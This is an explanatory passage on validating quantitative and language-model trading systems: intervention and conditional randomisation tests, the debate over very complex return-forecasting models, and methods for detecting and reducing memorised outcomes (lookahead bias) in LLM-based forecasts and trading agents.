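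The survey appears to have three times its true weight because it is correlated with the lorry count. The line accounts for only 60% of the variation in the forecasts. The unexplained 40% is a reason to look for another source, though a more complicated use of the survey could leave a similar gap. Two runs that produce different forecasts from identical declared inputs are stronger evidence of another source, if the program doesn't use random numbers.

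Attribution scores also can't separate sources of information that share an input column. A high score for headlines could reflect the news in the text or an outcome that the language model memorized in training.

Scores are still useful for deciding what to check first. A leak as strong as the centred averages would probably rank near the top, and the validator could then examine the column's dates. The validator should test correlated columns as a group, so that copies don't mask one another's effect. When the validator already suspects a particular signal, Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing scores on cases that contain it. Because scores can produce false alarms on clean models, the validator still has to change the suspected input and see whether the trades change.

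## Changing inputs and measuring the effect on trades

An intervention test directly measures how an input source affects trades. The validator changes that source, holds the others fixed and compares the new trades with the old ones. Attribution scores can miss a dependence, as a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows, yet a clinical-trial study they cite treated eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero as irrelevant to the result.

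### Running the test

1. Name the suspected source and the route by which it could reach the decision.
2. Choose replacement values for it.
3. Recompute everything that the source influences and hold the rest fixed, including any random numbers the program uses.
4. Run both versions and record the changes in forecasts, positions and profit.

Suppose a validator suspects that the headline scorer in the hypothetical 500-stock model favours one news agency. The validator replaces that agency's name with another's in every headline and keeps the news, prices and volumes the same. The scores of 140 stocks change, which changes six of the 50 purchases. Two runs on the same day's original data had produced identical orders, so the agency's name caused the difference.

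Detecting this dependence from profit would have taken much longer. If each stock's daily return varies around the market's by 2%, independently of the others, swapping six of 50 holdings changes the portfolio's daily return by a random amount with a standard deviation of √12 × 2% / 50, or about 14 basis points. If the agency's name adds an average of 1 basis point a day, the average difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 770 trading days, or three years. Scores and orders are better for detecting the dependence, but the change in profit still matters because it shows how much money depends on the source.

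### Four kinds of replacement

The choice of replacement values determines what the test measures. In the earlier example, a model forecasts an electronics maker's return from a consumer survey S and a lorry count U, using (1/6)S + (4/6)U. Four different changes to the lorry count give very different results:

| Change to the lorry count | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle it across days | The damage if the feed delivered unrelated values | Average squared error rises from 0.17 to 1.28 |
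| Redraw it to suit each day's survey | The present model's reliance on what the count adds to the survey | Error rises to 0.83 |
| Raise it by one unit on a chosen day | The effect on one decision | Forecast rises by 0.67 |
| Remove it and refit the model | The loss if the builders gave it up | Error rises to 0.50 |

The second row uses a conditional draw, a random value that is plausible given the other inputs. On days with survey value S, the lorry count has a mean of S/2 and a variance of 0.75. The error is 0.50 when only the survey is informative, and replacing the lorry count with a conditional draw adds (4/6)² × 0.75, or 0.33, to that.

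Shuffling an input's values, as permutation importance does, can create impossible data. Suppose a stock trades between $99 and $101 and closes at $100.50, and the model uses the close's position within the day's range, which is 0.75. Shuffling might give the stock another company's close of $180, which puts the position at 40.5. The real figure always lies between 0 and 1, so the model's response to 40.5 is little evidence of how it ordinarily trades. Drawing the close conditional on the day's high and low would keep it between $99 and $101.

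Conditional draws can also hide a dependence. If the data contain the closing price in both dollars and cents, each column determines the other. A conditional draw for one column then returns its original value, so the trades don't change even if the model relies heavily on that column. To detect the dependence, the validator has to change both columns together.

Edited scenarios are suited to testing text and event inputs. For example, a tester can rewrite an earnings headline to report a disappointment instead of a success. The other inputs may still contradict the edit. If the share price has already jumped on the real news, a model that gives more weight to the price than to the rewritten headline may be behaving sensibly.

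Removing a source and retraining the model shows whether the builders need that source, but not whether the current model uses it, as the earlier case of two identical columns showed. Retraining can also change trades by chance, so the validator should compare several models trained with the source against several trained without it. For a pretrained language model, removing a source would mean training again without the suspect text, which few trading firms could afford.

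### Testing from a record of decisions

Sometimes the validator has a record of forecasts but cannot run the model that made them. The conditional randomisation test can then check whether the forecasts carry information about a suspected source X beyond what the declared inputs Z supply:

1. Estimate how X varies given Z, preferably from separate data.
2. Draw many artificial versions of X from that distribution.
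3. Measure how strongly the forecasts are related to the real X and to each artificial one.
4. Count the exceedances, which are the artificial versions with a relation at least as strong as the real one.

The p-value is

p = (1 + exceedances) / (1 + draws)

Suppose an outside company sells daily forecasts for the electronics maker and says the survey is its only input. The validator has 60 days of forecasts and suspects that they also reflect the lorry count. The validator subtracts S/2 from the count and finds that the remainder has a correlation of 0.36 with the forecasts. Of 999 artificial counts treated the same way, four give a correlation at least as strong, so p = (1 + 4) / (1 + 999) = 0.005.

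If the forecasts contained no information about the lorry count beyond what the survey provides, the real count would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top five would be 5 in 1,000. The smallest possible p-value with 999 draws is 0.001. A validator who tests 100 sources and divides the usual 5% threshold among them needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less for each source, which requires at least 1,999 draws per source.

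A low p-value is evidence that the declared list of inputs is incomplete, but it doesn't prove that the company reads the lorry count. Its model might use card payments or some other undeclared measure of consumer demand, which would produce the same pattern. Only changing the lorry count would show whether it affects the forecasts.

The p-value is valid only if the artificial versions come from the right distribution. Suppose the company uses only the survey, but the validator shuffles the lorry count instead of redrawing it conditional on the survey. The forecasts have a correlation of 0.63 with the real count, because the survey and the count both follow consumer demand. Correlations with shuffled counts vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the correlation with the real count would almost certainly exceed all 999 of them and give a p-value of 0.001.

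Smaller mistakes matter more as the record grows. If the validator subtracts 0.4S instead of 0.5S, the remainder keeps a correlation of 0.16 with the survey. Over 60 days, that correlation is little more than one standard deviation from zero and would usually go unnoticed. Over 1,000 days, it is about five standard deviations from zero, and the test would nearly always wrongly flag an honest supplier. Drawing each day's artificial count separately can also cause false alarms, because real series often drift for weeks and two drifting series can easily move together by chance. An overfitted distribution makes the test miss real dependences, because the artificial counts become near copies of the real ones.

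### Planted signals and clean results

To find out what a test can detect, the validator can plant signals of known strength and count how often the test finds them. For the lorry count, this means building artificial forecasts that mix the survey with a chosen amount of the count. If the days are independent and the conditional distribution is right, a test at the 5% level should find roughly these shares:

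| Planted correlation, beyond the survey | Found with 60 days | Found with 250 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 89% |
| 0.4 | 89% | Over 99% |

The validator should also run the test on artificial forecasts with no planted signal. The test should flag about 5% of them, and a rate of 20% would suggest a badly estimated distribution. The planted signal needs to resemble the suspected one, because a test that finds an extra column of numbers may still miss a takeover outcome that a language model remembers.

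A test that finds no effect still gives an upper limit on how often the source could be altering the orders. If a source alters the orders on a share q of days, the probability of seeing no effect on n independent days is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% with n = 300 gives q = 0.00994. A validator who finds no effect on 300 independent days can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the source alters the orders on no more than about 1% of days, or two to three trading days a year. If the test catches only 80% of real effects, as estimated from planted signals, the limit rises to about 1.24%.

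This calculation requires trials that are independent and drawn from the conditions in which the model will trade. Five hundred stocks scored on one day share the same settings and market, so they do not count as 500 independent trials. A random sample of days can also miss rare triggers, such as a 5% fall in the market. If such falls occur on 0.2% of days, a random sample of 300 days has a 55% chance of containing none. The validator should deliberately add days with these triggers and report their results separately.

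### Edited inputs in *Profit Mirage*

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published the best-known use of edited scenarios on trading agents in *Profit Mirage*. They tested five published agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has a training cutoff of October 2023, and concluded that the agents were repeating memorized history. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the experiment shows how hard it is to separate memory from other causes.

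The researchers chose ten large American technology and internet stocks and, for each, 30 important dates between January 2022 and June 2023. They changed or removed news events, replaced price histories with averages or random walks, and altered technical and accounting indicators. Then they counted how many of each agent's predictions stayed the same and measured how much the agent's stated confidence in those unchanged predictions moved.

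| Agent | Predictions unchanged | Average change in confidence when the prediction stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| FinMem | 82% | 0.13 |
| QuantAgent | 78% | 0.16 |
| FinAgent | 72% | 0.22 |
| FinCON | 71% | 0.25 |
| TradingAgents | 69% | 0.30 |

Li and colleagues treat the high figures in the middle column as evidence of memory. But an agent can keep its prediction for other reasons. It may give little weight to the item that changed, or its response may be too small to change the prediction. The last column suggests that responses were often too small, especially with TradingAgents.

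An agent that ignores its inputs can also score highly without remembering anything. If it randomly picks "buy" 80% of the time and "hold" and "sell" 10% each, two of its runs will agree 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). Repeating each case with identical inputs would have shown how much of the change was random, but the paper reports no such runs.

Some edits were also inconsistent. For Nvidia's results of May 2022, the researchers cut the reported revenue from $8.29 billion to $7.64 billion but left the prices and technical indicators unchanged. For Tesla in October 2022, they turned a rising five-day price history into a falling one and meant to make the indicators more pessimistic, but the published values moved in the opposite direction. One momentum indicator, the RSI, went from 28.0, which the paper labels oversold, to a neutral 47.8, and another, the MACD, rose from −18.26 to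 −0.93. An agent that weighed the falling prices against the improved indicators could reasonably have kept its prediction.

A separate test gave evidence that language models could recall market outcomes from the period. The researchers put 2,000 questions about January 2022 to June 2023 to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3, such as what Nvidia's closing price was on a given day. A price within 1% of the correct figure scored a full point, and one within 3% scored half a point. Average scores ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on the effects of events. The researchers tested the models on their own, not as trading agents, so the results show that the outcomes were available to an agent built on GPT-4o but not that the agents used them when trading.

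The fall in returns after the cutoff is more direct evidence. The five agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in the second and third quarters of 2021 and again in the second half of 2024. The market gained similar amounts in the two periods, 13.79% and 13.35%, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower. FinMem had the most unchanged predictions and the largest fall in return, while TradingAgents had the fewest and the smallest.

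This pattern fits memory better than insensitivity alone, since there is no reason to expect an agent that ignored its inputs to do so well in 2021. But two half-year periods can differ in many ways besides market return, such as which stocks rose and how well the news explained why. In a later comparison, covering July 2024 to June 2025, TradingAgents earned more than buying and holding on all six assets tested. Six assets in one year are weak evidence of skill, but the result doesn't fit the paper's claim that such agents only repeat history.

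The researchers also ran an experiment similar to a planted-signal test. They fine-tuned two smaller language models on news and prices for 30 large companies from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% in one model and from 55% to 77% in the other, while accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth in both. Training on the outcomes clearly helped the models predict them. The paper does not compare the models' responses to the edited scenarios before and after this training, which would have shown whether memory raises the share of unchanged predictions.

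Another missing control is to apply the same edits to dates after the training cutoff, whose outcomes GPT-4o could not have memorized. If 75% of predictions stayed the same both before and after the cutoff, insensitivity to the edits would be enough to explain the result. If the share fell to 50% after the cutoff, memorization would become a much more likely cause. With 300 independent cases in each period, the standard error of that difference would be about 4 percentage points, small enough to distinguish these outcomes.

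FactFin, the researchers' proposed remedy, uses a language model to write trading code and favours code whose predictions change when the inputs do. Only 24% to 34% of its predictions stayed the same after the inputs were edited. But an agent choosing among buy, sell and hold at random with equal probability would keep 33%, so a low share of unchanged predictions doesn't show that FactFin responded to the edits correctly. FactFin did, however, beat the nine other systems in the test on all six assets in the period after GPT-4o's release.

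### The dispute over very complex models

A dispute among finance researchers depends on the same choice of replacement values. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou argued in 2024 that return forecasts improve as models grow far larger than their training data. *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025) describes the main experiment, which forecasts the American stock market's monthly return from 15 predictors, including dividend yields, inflation and the previous month's return. The software turns these into up to 12,000 features, each the sine of a random weighted sum of the predictors, and refits the model on only the latest 12 months.

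With 12,000 weights and 12 returns, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. The method picks the set with the smallest weights. Adding features increases the number of possible sets, so the selected weights shrink and the forecasts become less erratic. The largest models reached a Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 over 1926 to 2020. Kelly advises using as many features as the computer can handle, but not adding irrelevant predictors.

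Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that these models learn almost nothing from 12 months of data. When a model has more features than observations and fits them exactly, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns it trained on:

forecast = w₁ × (latest return) + w₂ × (return before that) + … + w₁₂ × (oldest return)

The weight on each past month's return depends on how closely that month's predictors resemble today's. With thousands of random features, the similarity between two months is approximately exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between their predictor values. Most of the predictors change slowly, so recent months are usually the most similar to the present. If the distance is 0.3 for last month and 1 for a month half a year ago, their similarities are 0.84 and 0.14. The forecast therefore gives more weight to recent returns, so trading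 on it is a momentum strategy.

If the predictors become twice as volatile, those distances double and the similarities fall to 0.49 and 0.0003. The exact weights also depend on how similar the past months are to one another, but the model still bets less on momentum in volatile periods. Nagel calls this volatility-timed momentum.

A simple rule imitates the complex model well. The rule gives the latest return a weight of 12/78, the one before it 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the weighted sum by the predictors' average variance. The rule's information ratio (average alpha divided by the standard deviation of alpha) was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the complex model. Controlling for the market and this rule reduced the complex model's alpha by about two-thirds, and it was no longer statistically significant. Both made almost all their gains before the end of the 1970s.

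Nagel then ran two intervention tests. The first added an artificial component to the market's returns so that gains tended to reverse. A model that learned from its training data should have stopped trading on momentum, but this one continued and lost money.

In the second test, Nagel replaced each predictor with a randomized version. He split the predictor's monthly movement into an expected part and a surprise, flipped the sign of each surprise at random and rebuilt the series. The new predictors changed as slowly as the originals and were volatile at the same times, but contained much less information about the economy.

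| Data given to the complex model | Information ratio |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.255 |
| Returns altered to reverse | −0.193 |
| Predictors rebuilt with random signs | 0.228 |

The second test suggests that the model mainly uses the last 12 returns, along with how steady the predictors have been. A validator who read the model's list of declared inputs would see dividend yields and inflation and assume that the forecasts reflected them.

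In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply that the recent criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. Lecture slides by Yang (양, 2025), *Virtue of Complexity*, list three answers to Nagel. First, when Kelly and Malamud replaced the predictors with artificial ones that were equally persistent but unrelated to returns, the forecasting power disappeared. Second, they argue that a model can't be expected to find a pattern when someone changes only the returns. Third, they describe Nagel's simple rule as a distillation of the complex model, a compact copy that someone could write only after seeing what the complex model did.

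The two replacement tests preserved different properties of the original predictors, so their results do not necessarily conflict. According to Nagel, the artificial predictors in Kelly and Malamud's test had constant volatility, which removed the signal for when to bet less. Nagel's artificial predictors kept the original volatility pattern. Both results are what one would expect if the model's success depends on that pattern. Nagel concedes that the pattern might help to predict returns, so his test may not remove all useful information.

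The results from the altered returns are harder to explain away. The model had some information about reversals, because the previous month's return was one of its 15 predictors, yet it kept trading in the wrong direction. The distillation argument explains how someone might discover the simple rule, but it doesn't show that the complex model learned from its 12 months of returns that the rule was profitable. Nagel has the better evidence on that narrower question.

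The finding doesn't apply to all large models. Nagel accepts that many predictors can help if the method limits their weights, and he thinks models of individual stocks trained on 360 months probably learn real patterns. But in models of the whole market, the mechanical momentum strategy also appeared with training windows of 60 and 120 months.

A large penalty on a model's weights can have the unintended effect of making the model almost ignore its predictors. Elmore and Strauss (2025) found that with such a penalty, the complex model's forecasts had a correlation of 97.5% with the plain average of the past 12 months' returns.

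Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, works out when models of this type can beat a forecast of zero. They need a penalty above a minimum that rises as the signal in the data gets weaker. In one theoretical case, where the true relation is spread evenly over all the patterns the features can represent, no penalty is enough. If the relation between predictors and returns changes after training, the model needs a stronger signal to beat the zero forecast. When the signal also weakens after training, adding random features increases the resulting distortion.

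## Testing language models for remembered outcomes

A backtest can give a language model only correctly dated headlines and still get answers shaped by later events, because restricting the inputs doesn't remove what the model learned in training. On 28 July 2020, for example, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. For a model trained in 2023, the training data probably included both the announcement and later accounts of the rise. If a backtest gives that model the original headline and asks whether the news is good for the stock, a "yes" could come from a sensible reading of the headline or from memory of the rise.

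In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) used the Kodak case to show that a model can recall an outcome from its training data without being given any news. They gave Llama 3.3, an openly available Meta model with a training cutoff of December 2023, only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020. The model's estimated probability that the stock had risen was about 99.99%.

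### Why an instruction to ignore the future fails

Instructing a model to ignore later events does not change its weights. During training, reports of Kodak's rise strengthened the links between the company, the date and words such as "surged", and those links can still affect the probability of each word the model produces. Ordinary training also does not label facts with the date they became public, so the model has no reliable way to separate what investors knew on 28 July from what they learned on 29 July.

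Gao and colleagues cite experiments by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models reproduced old economic figures almost exactly, even when told to respect historical dates. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) put a similar instruction in every prompt of a test on company earnings: "Do not use anything you may remember about what happened afterwards." One trading agent still earned far more when the prompts included company names, but only on events from before its training cutoff.

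### The recall test, step by step

Gao and colleagues' test compares how well a model forecasts outcomes it seems to remember with how well it forecasts the rest.

1. Show the model a headline and ask whether the news is good, neutral or bad for the stock. Record the answer as a signal of +1, 0 or −1.
2. In a separate prompt, give only the company's name, its ticker and the date of the outcome. Ask whether the stock went up or down that day, and allow the answer "unknown".
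3. Read the probabilities the model gives to "up", "down" and "unknown", and compute the recall score, L = P(up) + P(down).
4. Check whether P(up) − P(down) predicts the actual returns.
5. Test whether the headline signal predicts returns better when L is high.
6. Repeat the steps for dates after the training cutoff.

If the model gives 70% to "up", 10% to "down" and 20% to "unknown", the recall score is 0.8, the total probability given to "up" and "down". A model that is confident but wrong would also score highly, which is why the test includes step 4.

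Step 5 uses a regression, which finds the coefficients that best fit the data:

return = a + b × signal + c × L + d × (signal × L) + error

Gao and colleagues also give each company and each date its own constant, to remove market-wide moves and average differences between companies. A one-step rise in the signal, such as from neutral to good, has an effect of b + dL. If memory plays no part in the forecasts, the signal should work equally well at every level of recall, so d should be zero. A positive d suggests that remembered outcomes are improving the forecasts.

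### Results for 91,357 headlines

The main test used Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 American companies from 2012 to 2023. The estimated effect of a one-step rise in the signal on the next day's return, in percentage points, was

0.141 + 0.162 × L

The signal's effect rises from 0.141 at a recall score of 0 (no recall of the outcome) to 0.303 at a score of 1 (complete confidence in recall). The difference of 0.162 is 3.64 standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The average recall score was 0.41, so about a third of the signal's average effect was linked to recall.

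In about 42% of cases the model gave nearly all the probability to "unknown", while in 23% the recall score was at least 0.95. The answers to the date-only question also predicted returns without any headline, but only in the half of the sample with higher recall scores. To check whether the recall score was just another measure of the model's confidence in its forecast, Gao and colleagues added that confidence to the regression. The recall coefficient barely changed, from 0.162 to 0.163.

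In a second test, the model read 106,994 transcripts of company earnings calls and forecast investment spending two quarters later. It rarely reported remembering these outcomes, and 96% of recall scores were below 0.2. The link between recall and forecasting success was again positive, but only 2.01 standard errors from zero.

In the slides *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the average recall score for headlines peaked at 0.88 in 2020, then fell to 0.39 in 2021, 0.18 in 2022, 0.016 in 2023 and 0.000 in 2024. Recall had therefore almost vanished a year before the official cutoff, perhaps because the training text contained fewer accounts of recent events. A validator should measure recall month by month rather than assume that it stops at the documented cutoff.

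The signal became stronger after the cutoff. Its coefficient was 0.436 on 7,568 headlines from 2024, compared with 0.209 for the earlier years in a regression that left out recall. A validator who compared only these two figures would see no sign of a memory problem, but changes in the market and the news between periods can hide one.

Gao and colleagues also report that the link between recall and forecasting success was no longer statistically significant in 2024, but that result is compatible with both no effect and an unchanged one. Because every recall score that year was below 0.0001, the effect is easier to compare per standard deviation of the score. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall raised the signal's coefficient by 0.067 before the cutoff and 0.058 after it, with a standard error of about 0.054 for the later figure.

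Scores this small are unlikely to reflect memories of actual outcomes. If the differences among them instead reflect something like a company's fame, that might also explain part of the earlier result. The loss of recall is much stronger evidence that the date-only question measures what was in the model's training data.

### What the recall test assumes

Gao and colleagues describe a contaminated forecast as

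forecast = predictable return + γ × L × surprise

The surprise is the part of the return that nobody could have predicted, and γ is the share of a fully remembered surprise that enters the forecast. Their proof that a positive d reveals contamination makes several assumptions:

- The recall score is unrelated to both the predictable return and the surprise.
- Surprises are equally variable at every level of recall.
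- Less than the whole of a remembered surprise enters the forecast.
- The return per unit of forecast never falls as recall rises, and increases over at least part of the range.

The framework also assumes that a memory-free forecast equals the expected return. A signal of +1, 0 or −1 can't satisfy this assumption, because good news typically moves a volatile stock further than a steady one. Volatile stocks also attract more coverage, so the model may recall their outcomes more often. The signal would then look stronger when recall is high, even if the model never used its memory. A validator can check for this by adding signal × recent volatility to the regression.

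The last assumption on the list can fail when contamination is severe. If v is the variance of the predictable return and s the variance of the surprise, the return per unit of forecast is

(v + γLs) / (v + γ²L²s)

Suppose surprises account for 99% of the variance in returns and γ is 0.5. The formula gives 1 at zero recall, 4.8 at a recall score of 0.1 and 2.0 at full recall. Because the value rises and then falls, a straight line fitted to it could show no increase, and the test would miss the contamination. If γ is 1, a forecast at full recall copies the actual return, and the formula gives 1, the same as for a forecast without memory. Gao and colleagues exclude that case and suggest estimating the relation separately at several levels of recall. The problem is smaller for the headline signal, whose variance can't grow much because it has only three possible values.

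The test requires past outcomes, a known training cutoff and the probabilities behind the model's answers. Models with public weights and some commercial services provide these probabilities. Otherwise the validator can estimate them, less precisely, by asking the same question many times with random sampling turned on and counting the answers. Each answer should be a single token, and web search has to be off so the model can't look up the outcome.

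The test adds only one short question per forecast. It can show that contamination is likely, but it can't show how much profit to subtract from the backtest. It can also miss contamination, because a model trained to avoid guessing may answer "unknown" even when its memory of the outcome affects its forecasts.

### Trading agents with and without company names

Wang tested whether memory affects actual trading decisions, using 56 large American stocks in 2020, 2022 and 2026 up to early November. There were two tests:

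- **Before earnings:** agents could trade ahead of 598 scheduled earnings announcements. They decided two trading days before the market's reaction, opened the position the next morning and closed it at the end of the reaction day.
- **After bad news:** agents could trade after 409 falls of at least 3% that came with bad news. They opened the position the next morning and held it for 20 trading days.

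All the inputs came from before the decision. They included headlines and recent prices. The earnings test also included short selling, trades by company insiders and results from similar companies.

Each agent made every decision twice, once in a named run and once in a blind run. The named run showed the ticker and the dates. The blind run replaced the company's name with an alias, masked names and dates in the headlines, and rescaled prices so that their level did not reveal the company or the date. A scan of 4,830 blind prompts from the earnings test found no tickers, company names or dates.

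Wang ran four of the five language models on the full samples and the fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only on recent events. Wang compared the agents with simple strategies, including always buying, following the stock's recent trend and following the reactions of similar companies. Another control was a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, fitted to the same numerical inputs.

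No agent reliably beat the simple strategies. Always buying before earnings gained an average of 18.1 basis points per announcement after costs, and the logistic regression gained 22.1. The agents mostly bought too. They predicted the direction of the reaction correctly 47.3% to 54.5% of the time, and only named runs exceeded the 54.2% needed for statistical significance.

After bad news, buying every falling stock beat the average of the 56 stocks by 0.94 percentage points over 20 days, and no agent's selection did significantly better. The agent built on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash bought 96% of the falling stocks when it used four calls and was given names.

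The clearest sign of memory came from the multi-step Gemini agent in the earnings test:

| Result per announcement, in basis points | Before the training cutoff | After the training cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Named run, return after costs | +32.6 | −25.5 |
| Named alpha minus blind alpha | +30.3 | −22.0 |
| 95% interval for that difference | +16.5 to +46.2 | −44.9 to +0.2 |

For the other three models, named and blind runs of this agent differed by less than 7 basis points in either period.

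Wang also ran a memory probe, which asks a model for predictions without giving it market data. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna received the ticker, sector, dates and time of day of each announcement. It predicted the direction correctly for 59.2% of the 461 announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% of the 137 after it. It proposed 173 trades before the cutoff and none afterwards. Over the whole sample, its predictions were correct 57.9% of the time, more often than those of any agent that had the headlines and prices.

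Yet the trading agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna did almost equally well with and without names. Memory probes, including the recall questions in *Profit Mirage*, can't replace a test of the trading system itself.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports an earlier benchmark in which the same model guessed how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 is a perfect ordering. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. For periods after the cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.55. This is stronger evidence of memory than the earnings probe gave, perhaps because training text describes large moves over several weeks more often than the reaction to one announcement.

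### Chance and changed markets as rival explanations

The fall from 59.2% to 53.3% could easily be due to chance. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.592 × 0.408 / 461 + 0.533 × 0.467 / 137) = 0.048

The fall of 5.9 percentage points is therefore only about 1.2 standard errors. At the same accuracies, Wang would have needed about 720 announcements after the cutoff, instead of 137, for the difference to reach two standard errors. An accuracy of 59.2% is well above 50%, and it is reasonable to suspect memory when a model achieves it without any market data. The comparison across the cutoff adds little to that evidence.

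Market conditions also changed. Always buying before earnings gained 71.2 basis points per announcement in 2020 and 4.1 in 2022, but lost 32.6 in 2026. Any agent that mostly buys would therefore seem to lose its skill in 2026, even if it remembered nothing. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose cutoff is January 2025, every event before the cutoff came from 2020 or 2022 and every event after it came from 2026, so comparing returns across the cutoff can't separate its effect from that of the change in the market.

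Comparing named and blind runs on the same events removes much of this problem, because market conditions are the same in both. For the multi-step Gemini agent, the advantage of seeing names fell by about 52 basis points after the cutoff, which is nearly four standard errors if the two periods are treated as independent. This is the most striking of 12 such comparisons, across four models and three versions of the agent, but it would remain significant after correcting for all 12. But Wang ran each model only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

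A general preference for certain companies could produce a similar pattern. An agent that favours famous technology companies when it sees their names would do better in years when those companies do well and worse when they do badly, even if it remembers no particular announcements. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* suggests distinguishing preference from memory by asking the model about the same company on several dates. A model that is equally confident about every date probably has a fixed opinion of the company, while one whose confidence varies may be recalling specific outcomes.

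The results after bad news show that names can also help for legitimate reasons. Named runs did better than blind runs in six of eight comparisons, but for the agents that used four calls, the advantage didn't shrink after the cutoff. Knowing which company has fallen may help a model judge the news, in which case hiding the name removes useful information as well as any help from memory.

### Choosing a remedy

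Validators can reduce the effect of remembered outcomes in four main ways, and the choice depends on what the backtest is for and how much access the firm has to the model.

| Situation | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The firm must decide whether to trade with real money | Test only after the cutoff |
| The test needs many years of history, and a small model can do the task | Use a model trained only on earlier text |
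| The firm wants to check old results from a model it can't modify | Hide names and dates, and measure the information lost |
| The firm runs the model's weights itself and wants to compare candidates before a live trial | Subtract remembered content as the model writes |

### Hiding names and dates

Anonymisation works with any model, including one that a firm can use only through an outside company's service. Its main drawback is that it removes meaning. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. The layoffs may signal deepening trouble at a struggling retailer but careful cost control at a profitable technology company. Once software hides the company and the number, the two announcements look the same.

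Wu and colleagues measured this loss with 2,488 earnings-call transcripts from after the training cutoff of GPT-4o mini, so the model couldn't have learned the outcomes in training. The model estimated the chance that the credit-rating agency S&P would downgrade each company within a year. They then compared scores from the original text with scores from two anonymised versions:

| Text | Rise in downgrade probability for a one-standard-deviation rise in the score | Company names the model could still identify |
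|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 percentage points | Not applicable |
| Names, dates and figures replaced with labels | 4.7 percentage points | 67% |
| Text masked and reworded by a language model | 4.9 percentage points | 9% |

One method replaces identifying details with simple labels. A more thorough method masks the text, tests whether a language model can still identify the company or date, and rewords the text if it can, for up to three rounds. Both methods weakened the score by roughly a fifth, but simple labels left two-thirds of the companies identifiable. Restoring either the figures and dates or the names of people and organisations recovered more of the lost information than restoring place names.

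Some of the damage came from the model citing different evidence after the text was anonymized. Wu and colleagues attribute a larger share, almost 60%, to cases where the model cited the same passage but judged the risk differently. A validator can't prevent those cases just by making sure anonymization keeps the key sentences.

The gap between named and blind results is therefore not a pure measure of memory. A validator can estimate the part due to lost information from events after the cutoff, when memory can't help:

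memory effect = (named − blind before the cutoff) − (named − blind after the cutoff)

If names add 10 basis points before the cutoff and 4 after it, the estimated effect of memory is 6 basis points. This assumes that names are equally useful in both periods, which could be false if the market changed a lot. In the downgrade task, Wu and colleagues found no sign that the original text's advantage over anonymised text was larger before the cutoff. A validator with only pre-cutoff transcripts might have seen the weaker anonymised results and wrongly concluded that anonymisation had removed a bias.

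Where outcomes are scarce, Wu and colleagues propose a warning measure that doesn't need them:

gap = |A/ρ − R|

R and A are the scores from the original and anonymised text, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is their correlation. If ρ is 0.9, a document with R = 2 and A = 0.9 has a gap of 1. Anonymised scores were less informative for documents with larger gaps, so a validator can inspect those documents first.

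### Models trained only on earlier text

A dated language model learns only from text written before a chosen date. If the date filter works, the model can't remember anything from after that date, so the backtest can keep the company names. *DatedGPT* showed that leaving out later text doesn't always lower simulated returns.

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) compared three standard language models with three commercial dated models, called Pitinf, whose effective cutoff was January 2020. Trading agents built on each model managed five large technology stocks in mid-2021 and again in the second half of 2024. Between the two periods, the agents' return above that of holding the five stocks fell by 15 to 22 percentage points for the standard models and rose by 0.3 to 1.3 points for the dated models.

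Memory would produce this pattern, but five stocks over two half-years are very little evidence. A control strategy that traded at random also fell by 10 points relative to holding the stocks, so differences between the periods could explain much of the standard models' decline.

The usual drawback of dated models is their small size. The academic ones listed by Gao and colleagues have at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading general models, and may interpret complicated documents less well. A long backtest also needs a series of models with successive cutoffs, because a single early model would lack recent information in the later years. Filtering by date can also fail, for instance when someone updates an old web page without changing its date. If a company sells a dated model without disclosing its training text, the validator can still ask date-only questions about events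 after the claimed cutoff, and accurate answers would show that the training text included later material.

### Subtracting memory as the model writes

A language model gives every possible next token a numerical score and converts the scores into probabilities. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* proposes FinCAD, which runs the model on two prompts at once. One contains the full financial information. The other leaves that information out and encourages the model to recall what happened. The software combines the two sets of scores:

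adjusted score = (1 + α) × full-prompt score − α × memory-prompt score

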